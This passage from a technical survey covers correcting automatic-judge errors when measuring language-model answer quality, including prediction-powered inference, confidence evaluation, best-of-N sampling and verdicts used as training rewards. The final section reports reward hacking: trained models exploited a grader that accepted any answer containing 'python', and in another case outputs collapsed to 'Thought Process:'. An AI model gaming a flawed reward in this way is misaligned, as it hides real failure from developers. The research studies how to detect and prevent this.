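Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 0.5. If both are 0.90, the judge helps when the true rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. With that judge and a true rate of 0.5, 56 labels combined with unlimited verdicts would give an estimate as precise as 100 labels alone.

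One study compared seven judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' responses. In comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an older model, no judge was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The extra variance can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues used judges to estimate how often each of six models would win, labelling a random 10% of the comparisons and repeating this 100 times. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates ranked the models correctly 86% of the time, but the corrected rates did so 46% of the time. With Gemini 3 Flash, correction raised this share from 0% to 37%. When they labelled 40% of the comparisons, correction also improved GPT-4.1's share, from 61% to 75%.

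### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no use of sensitivity or specificity. Researchers measure how far the judge's rate is from the human rate on the labelled sample, and subtract that gap from the judge's rate on the other responses:

θ̂ = p̂ − (judge's rate on the labelled sample − human rate on the labelled sample).

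For OPT-30B, the gap is 0.556 − 0.532 = 0.024. If the classifier accepted 55% of many more responses from the same model to similar prompts, the corrected estimate would be 0.55 − 0.024 = 0.526.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (p̂ − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the weight that minimises the variance. For OPT-30B, that weight would be about 0.52 with unlimited verdicts from the judge. As J approaches 0, so does the weight, and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead divides by a number close to zero, which makes its estimates too unstable to use.

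The table gives the standard errors for OPT-30B, assuming 500 independent labels and unlimited verdicts on responses of the same kind.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.037 |
| Human labels alone | 0.022 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.022 |
| PPI++ | 0.019 |

Here PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 680 human labels alone. It can reduce the standard error by at most a fraction 1 − √(1 − R²), where R² is the squared correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the human labels. For this classifier R² is 0.27, so the reduction is 14%.

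A weaker judge adds almost no precision. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found an R² of at most 0.085, which limits the reduction in interval width to 4.3%. The paper's main label-based correction was typically no more precise than the human ratings alone, and its intervals were wider. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) had better results with a judge whose rate was off by about 13 percentage points. Three versions of the method corrected the bias and gave 90% intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone.

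In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples, even the original version of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, no other method can improve on PPI++ under the same assumptions.

Their simulations used 2,000 responses, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The true rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and sensitivity and specificity were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. They ran each setting 1,000 times. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the original method. When both were 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

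Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 comparisons for each of three pairs of models. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for the original method and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have contributed little.

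PPI++ is the better choice when the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being measured. If the labels come from an older or different set, the gap between the classifier's acceptance rate and the human one may have changed, because it depends on the true adequacy rate. Suppose the classifier accepts half of a new model's responses. With the OPT-30B labels, prediction-powered inference gives 0.50 − 0.024 = 0.48, while Rogan–Gladen gives 0.42, which is right if sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new model.

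Lee and colleagues simulated this situation with a true rate of 0.5 in the new responses and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the labelled sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. With their sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, prediction-powered inference would give 0.40 when the labelled sample's rate is 0.25 and 0.60 when it is 0.75.

### Whether error rates carry over to another model

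Researchers could save a lot of work by reusing old labels to measure a judge's error rates once, then using those rates to correct the adequacy rate of every new model. This requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on every model's answers.

The OPT results allow a small test, because the same classifier judged all four models' responses to the same 50 questions. The last column gives OPT-30B's observed rate of 0.556 after correction with the classifier's error rates on each model's responses.

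| Source of error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Corrected rate for OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.535 | 0.63 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.514 | 0.69 |
| OPT-13B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.532 | 0.55 |
| OPT-30B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.515 | 0.53 |

The adequacy rate from the human labels is 0.53, so correcting with the classifier's error rates on either of the two smallest models makes the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. With only 50 questions, chance could explain much of the difference. But the classifier was generally more lenient with the two larger models, which fits the finding in *CulturalRiddles* that judges wrongly accepted more of the strongest models' answers.

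Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the error that borrowed rates cause. If researchers correct model A's rate with error rates from model B, then with large samples the result is wrong by

[θ_A(s_A − s_B) − (1 − θ_A)(c_A − c_B)] / J_B.

For OPT-30B with the error rates of OPT-2.7B, this is (0.532 × 0.046 + 0.468 × 0.066) / 0.535 = 0.10, which matches the table. Dividing by J makes small differences matter more when the judge is weak.

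Fiedler then tested borrowed rates on two models that had answered questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The exam's answer key provided the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the labelled sample and the rest as the test. He corrected both models' rates with the error rates for Qwen 2.5. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

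| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| True accuracy | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Corrected with Qwen 2.5's error rates | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 0.048, but the judge's raw verdicts put it behind by 0.127. The correction widened that gap to 0.330, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.49. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the corrected gap was 0.218, again in the wrong direction, and its interval excluded zero. The judges' low specificity may come partly from the task, since a model can choose the right option after poor reasoning, or the wrong one after reasoning that looks sound.

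Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference then ran from −0.64 to +0.53 with Mistral Large. PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimate of 0.149 was about three times the true gap, and its interval of 0.06 to 0.24 just missed that gap.

PPI++ also needs new labels. Fiedler proved that when PPI++ uses one model's labels to correct another model's rate, it is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

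Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference clearly differs from zero. This check found a clear difference in biology but not in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet in mathematics the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 0.089 with one judge and 0.057 with the other, both with intervals that excluded zero, although the models were practically equal.

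The OPT results suggest another reason to compare sensitivity and specificity as well as J. All four models had nearly the same J, between 0.514 and 0.535, because higher sensitivity came with lower specificity. These changes offset each other in J, but they push the corrected rate in the same direction.

If the error rates differ, the safest remedy is to label a random sample of each model's answers and use PPI++. When the difference comes from something measurable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's rate and combining the results. Every group then needs enough answers labelled adequate and enough labelled inadequate. When researchers can't collect these labels, they can recalculate the corrected rate with a range of plausible error rates. For OPT-30B, the four pairs in the table would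 give corrected rates from 0.53 to 0.69.

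## What classifier errors do to the decisions built on them

Correcting for a classifier's errors works best on averages over many prompts, but many decisions concern one prompt or one answer. A system may use the classifier's verdicts to decide whether to trust an answer, or which of several answers to give. Developers may use them to compare confidence measures or to train a model. All of these uses depend on which answers the classifier misjudges, as well as how many.

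### Deciding when to trust an answer

Ilia and Aziz used AUROC to compare PROBAR's performance in selective prediction with that of entropy over raw text, semantic entropy and the OPT models' judgements of their own answers.

| Dataset | Test prompts | Answer to accept or withhold | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-COQA | 123 ambiguous and 123 unambiguous questions about passages | greedy response | GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict, with reference answers |
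| AmbigQA | 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions | greedy response | GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict, with reference answers |
| Provo | 100 openings of texts, plus 100 where the model saw an unrelated passage instead | one sampled next word | exact match with a word that people had suggested |

PROBAR generally had the highest AUROC on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Ilia and Aziz think it did better on the unambiguous ones because it can detect errors that a model repeats in most of its samples. The main exception was OPT-13B on AmbigQA, where PROBAR did not beat the other measures. The sampled answers to AmbigQA questions differed mostly in wording rather than meaning, which removes much of PROBAR's advantage over semantic entropy. But that doesn't explain why only one of the four models was an exception. OPT-13B was also the exception on a second set of Abg-COQA questions.

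PROBAR measures the adequacy of sampled answers, while semantic entropy measures their spread. For 50 Abg-COQA questions, Ilia and Aziz replaced every automatic step in both with their own labels. For all four models, PROBAR based on human verdicts had a much higher AUROC than semantic entropy based on human groupings. Even PROBAR with the Mistral classifier, which got about 24% of its verdicts wrong, did better on these questions than semantic entropy with human groupings.

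These 2024 tests were small and used models from 2022 that gave short answers, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The Provo result is also hard to reconcile with how lenient the next-word classifier was. In the labelled sample, it accepted 47 of 50 words from the right passages (an average PROBAR of 0.94) and 45 of 50 from unrelated ones (0.90). The sample's five passages may have been unusual, or small differences in PROBAR may have been enough to rank the prompts.

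Classifier errors make rankings of prompts by PROBAR less reliable. If two prompts have true adequacy rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and each gets ten responses, the better prompt gets the higher PROBAR about 98% of the time with a perfect judge, counting ties as half. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.72, as measured on OPT-30B's responses, the expected values narrow to 0.75 and 0.54, and the better prompt scores higher only about 84% of the time. The 84% figure assumes that the errors are independent, and shared errors would make the ranking worse.

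A good AUROC also doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. With the same error rates, a system that answers only when at least nine of ten responses pass would withhold its answer on 62% of the prompts whose responses are all adequate. If it required only five, it would answer 12% of the prompts to which the model never gives an adequate response. The cut-off should therefore come from labelled prompts judged by the same classifier, not from reading PROBAR as a probability.

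### Comparing confidence measures

Researchers who compare confidence measures to find the best one need to know which answers are correct, and they usually use an automatic grader to judge this. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) worked out how the grader's errors affect the comparison.

Suppose that the errors have nothing to do with the confidence measure, once we know whether an answer is really correct. Let a be the share of answers marked correct that are correct, and b the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. Researchers estimate AUROC from pairs of one answer marked correct and one marked wrong. With probability ab, both marks are right. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both are wrong, and the pair counts backwards. In the remaining pairs, the two answers are both correct or both wrong, so the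 measure has an even chance of putting them in the expected order. Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If a is 0.83 and b is 0.71, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.66 and a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.61. Both move towards 0.5, and the better measure drops more, but it still ranks higher whenever a + b is above 1 and the sample is large enough. Ilia and Aziz saw this larger drop in their own test, where replacing human labels with GPT-3.5 Turbo's lowered the scores of the most informative measures most.

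Classifier errors can change the ranking of confidence measures when the errors and a measure have a common cause, such as answer length. For example, the probability of the whole response, a simple confidence measure, tends to be lower for long responses because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Many text-matching graders also give long answers lower scores, because the extra words don't appear in the reference. A long correct answer is then likely to get both low confidence and a "wrong" label, which makes the measure seem better at detecting wrong answers than it is.

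For example, suppose there are 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group is long. A measure that scores short answers above long ones has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, because length is unrelated to correctness in this set. Suppose a grader then wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 long correct answers and makes no other errors. Of the 80 answers it marks correct, 50 are short (62.5%). Of the 120 it marks wrong, 50 are short (41.7%). The AUROC computed from the grader's labels is 0.5 + (0.625 − 0.417)/2 = 0.60 instead of 0.5.

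Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven graders, four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Answer length, used alone as a confidence measure, was competitive under many of the text-matching and text-similarity graders but came last under the language-model judges.

Four people also labelled each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and the language-model judges agreed best with these labels. The performance of several other graders depended heavily on the cut-off score for counting an answer as correct, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. The annotators were told to judge only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and to ignore their own knowledge. Agreement with their labels therefore measures how well a grader compares texts, and does not capture errors caused by wrong or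 incomplete references.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges as graders, but they warn against using the same model in the confidence measure, since its mistakes would then affect both the measure and the grades used to evaluate it. PROBAR is open to this problem because it relies on a judge. Ilia and Aziz reduced the risk by using Mistral models for PROBAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo for grading, and PROBAR still scored higher than the alternatives on the 50 questions with human labels. There was no such check on AmbigQA, so if the Mistral models and GPT-3.5 Turbo make the same mistakes about general knowledge, some of PROBAR's advantage there could be an artefact.

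Researchers can also make a preferred measure look good by choosing the grader. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, deliberately picked the most favourable grader for each of 14 measures. Semantic entropy ranked among the top three in 12.5% of cases under an average of several language-model judges, and in 33% under its most favourable grader. For answer length, the figure rose from 31% to 56%.

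Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest calculating AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Feng and colleagues point out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges make. If every judge sees the same incomplete reference list, they will all tend to reject the same correct answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest adding tasks where a program can check correctness exactly, such as writing code or solving math problems.

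### When wrong labels reverse a choice

Feng and colleagues studied how developers decide, before releasing a system, whether and how to adjust a model's stated probability that its answer is correct. This raw confidence is often too high or too low, so developers may replace it with a constant or adjust it with a formula fitted to labelled answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Developers then keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average of (p − Y)², where p is the confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

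To see how a grading error affects this choice, take one answer to which rule A gives confidence p_A and rule B gives p_B. With any label L, the difference between their squared errors is

(p_A − L)² − (p_B − L)² = p_A² − p_B² − 2L(p_A − p_B).

Only the last term contains the label. If a grader's score s replaces the human label Y, the difference therefore changes by

−2(p_A − p_B)(s − Y).

The average of this quantity over all answers equals the amount by which the grader shifts the comparison. An error has no effect if the two rules give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, a false rejection favours the rule with the lower confidence and a false acceptance favours the rule with the higher confidence.

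In one of the paper's examples, a correct answer has a raw confidence of 1.00, and the isotonic rule gives it 0.72. Scored against the human label, raw confidence is better, with a squared error of 0 against 0.08 for the isotonic rule. Exact match marks the answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference. The squared error then becomes 1 for raw confidence and 0.52 for the isotonic rule, so the isotonic rule looks much better. The isotonic rule's error minus the raw error shifts by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, where −0.28 is the difference in confidence and −1 is the change in the label.

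This happened often enough to reverse the overall result. Feng and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, answer questions from three datasets and state their confidence. Using only exact-match labels, they fitted the adjustments on 107 questions and chose the best rule for each model and dataset on another 48. They tested the chosen rules on 90 further questions. People judged 141 of the 180 answers to these questions correct or incorrect, and most of the other 39 were refusals.

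| Answers tested | Chosen rules minus raw confidence, exact-match labels | Chosen rules minus raw confidence, human labels | 95% interval, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 answers, pilot | −0.239 | +0.103 | 0.033 to 0.166 |
| 144 answers, fresh questions | −0.121 | +0.017 | −0.031 to 0.060 |

A lower Brier score is better, so the chosen rules looked 0.239 better than raw confidence in the pilot but were actually 0.103 worse. All of exact match's errors in the pilot were false rejections, so each made lower confidence score better.

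The chosen rules were therefore too cautious in practice. If a system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the rules would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence would, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. Moving the cut-off would not have fixed this, because when Feng and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs so that the rules accepted as many answers as raw confidence did, the rules let through 17 wrong answers, compared with 11 for raw confidence.

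The effect was much smaller on fresh questions (second row), and the interval includes zero. The rules had similar Brier scores by human labels on these questions, from 0.116 to 0.135, so choosing the wrong one made little difference. If refusals count as failures, the loss is 0.051 and the interval (0.010 to 0.089) excludes zero. The formula is exact, but it is still uncertain how often wrong labels lead to a much worse choice in practice.

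The effect of a grader's errors on a decision depends on which answers it misjudges, as well as on its average error. In one case, a five-point language-model judge led to the wrong rule for Qwen3-8B's answers to trivia questions. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the judge's errors among answers with the same model, dataset and human label, which left the total error unchanged, only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong rule.

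FactForm, their grader that looks up facts, led to the best rule in both sets above, but they had used those answers to develop it. On 998 new answers, FactForm and six of the eight older graders each led to a rule that was 0.002 worse than the best rule by human labels. Exact match and token F1 led to a rule that was 0.042 worse. A moderately good grader may therefore be enough for this decision.

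### Answering with an accepted sample

A system that samples several responses could use the classifier to pick one to show the user. The chance that an accepted response is adequate is the classifier's precision on that prompt, the share of correct acceptances among all acceptances. With a true adequacy rate θ, sensitivity s and specificity c, this is

P(adequate, given accepted) = sθ / [sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)].

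If a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.72, and 70% of the responses to a prompt are adequate, the probability that a response it judges adequate is in fact adequate is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.084) = 0.87. If only 10% are adequate, the probability falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.252) = 0.24. A verdict of "adequate" is therefore much weaker evidence on prompts that the model rarely answers adequately.

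Sampling again until the classifier accepts a response does not raise this probability, because each new response goes through the same test. It only makes it more likely that the system finds something to accept. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning an adequate response within N attempts as

P(adequate, given accepted) × [1 − (1 − q)^N],

where q is the share of responses that the classifier accepts. The table applies this to the two prompts.

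| True adequacy rate | Attempts | Returns an adequate response | Returns an inadequate response | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

On the harder prompt, nine more attempts add 16 percentage points of adequate responses and 49 points of inadequate ones. If an inadequate response does k times as much harm as an adequate one does good, giving an accepted response is worthwhile only when its chance of being adequate is above k/(1 + k). When the harm and good are equal, this threshold is 0.5, so the system should not answer the harder prompt, however many responses it can sample.

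Ilia and Aziz answered each of the 50 questions they had labelled by hand with a random response from those the classifier accepted, or gave no answer if it accepted none of the ten. The first column, calculated from their labels, gives the result that choosing a response at random without a classifier would achieve.

| Model | Any sampled response | Greedy response | Accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
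| OPT-2.7B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| OPT-13B | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| OPT-30B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Responses the classifier accepted were much better than unfiltered samples, but only about as good as the greedy response. With 50 questions, differences of a few points between the last two columns could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the accepted responses, because the system could skip questions while greedy decoding had to answer all of them.

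Developers often sample programs from a language model until one passes a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the ordinary tests of two benchmarks as the classifier and much larger test sets to determine which programs were actually correct. For many weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would let those models match it.

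They also found that once wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation was free. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so responses accepted late are less likely to be adequate than those accepted early. If a system receives the two kinds of prompt above equally often, 66% of the responses it accepts on the first attempt are adequate, but only 33% of those it first accepts on the fifth.

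Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs were wrong when weaker models wrote them. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true if a strong model's wrong programs are harder to detect but much rarer. Suppose that every correct program passes. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

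Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 0.931 to 0.955 for correct answers and from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 0.647 to 0.641. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

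False rejections do more harm when the system can't sample another answer. In a test on software repairs, Iyengar found that an agent with one attempt fixed 32.5% of the problems. When a language-model judge had to approve each repair first, this fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no others to offer. With more attempts, a stricter judge became worthwhile. Iyengar therefore recommends using a small labelled pilot to choose the number of samples and the strictness of the judge. On new tasks, these plans were within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan found in hindsight.

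PROBAR suggests another way to use the samples. A system that stops at the first accepted response ignores how many others the classifier would have rejected. On the two prompts above, the classifier accepts on average 6.4 and 3.3 of ten responses. If the system answers only when the classifier accepts at least five, it answers about 90% of the easier prompts and 21% of the harder ones. With equal numbers of easier and harder prompts, the share of its answers that are adequate rises from 0.56 to 0.75. This calculation assumes independent errors. If a classifier accepts the same wrong answer every time, the count can be high even though the answer is wrong.

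### Using verdicts to train a model

Developers also use automatic verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the grader is wrong.

If the errors depend only on whether a response is adequate, the error rates used above give adequate responses an average reward of 0.80 and inadequate ones 0.28. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the part common to both and leaves a difference of 0.52 (Youden's J), compared with 1 for a classifier without errors. Learning still goes in the right direction, but the signal is about half as strong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly slow learning while J is above 0, and its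 experiments on programming tasks reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome.

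Whether false acceptances do more damage than false rejections is unsettled. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of both errors while training a model on programming tasks, and compared the model's average test scores.

| False rejection rate | False acceptance rate 0.05 | False acceptance rate 0.30 | False acceptance rate 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
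| 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 0.50 | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Only the bottom-right cell, where J is 0 and the reward carries no information, is far below the rest. Almost all the runs used a single random seed, and some scores rose when errors were added, so the small differences are probably noise. The paper concludes that its results do not show that either error is generally preferable to the other. Gupta and Joshi report another experiment in which false acceptances did slightly more harm at the same J.

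Real graders make systematic errors, and the direction depends on the type of grader. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare mathematical answers by fixed rules almost never accept a wrong one, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Language-model judges accept wrong answers more often. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders that see a reference answer, as graders used for rewards usually do. The best was about 95.9% accurate on ordinary cases. On 1,000 cases where other models had disagreed, the best scored 87.9% and GPT-4o 72.6%. Most of the responses in those cases were wrong, so rejecting every one would have scored 70.9%.

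The worst outcomes come from false acceptances that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy on arithmetic was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another case, a language-model judge tended to accept responses that opened like the start of a reasoning process, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became only the words "Thought Process:". Error rates measured before training can't rule this out, because training changes the responses that the grader receives.

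Repeated false acceptances don't always lead to such a collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small programming model on the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded using the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 extra tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two copies differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

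In Zhang's experiment, most of the wrong programs that earned rewards were ones the model already wrote before training, and they did not become more common. The model had apparently not learned to exploit the tests. It had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a larger model or longer training might give a different result. Even without such exploitation, the reward overstated the model's progress.

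Developers can look for some of these errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. The counts predicted well on which tasks training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect errors the verifier accepts. They therefore checked some responses for correctness and used the results to correct the training signal. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.
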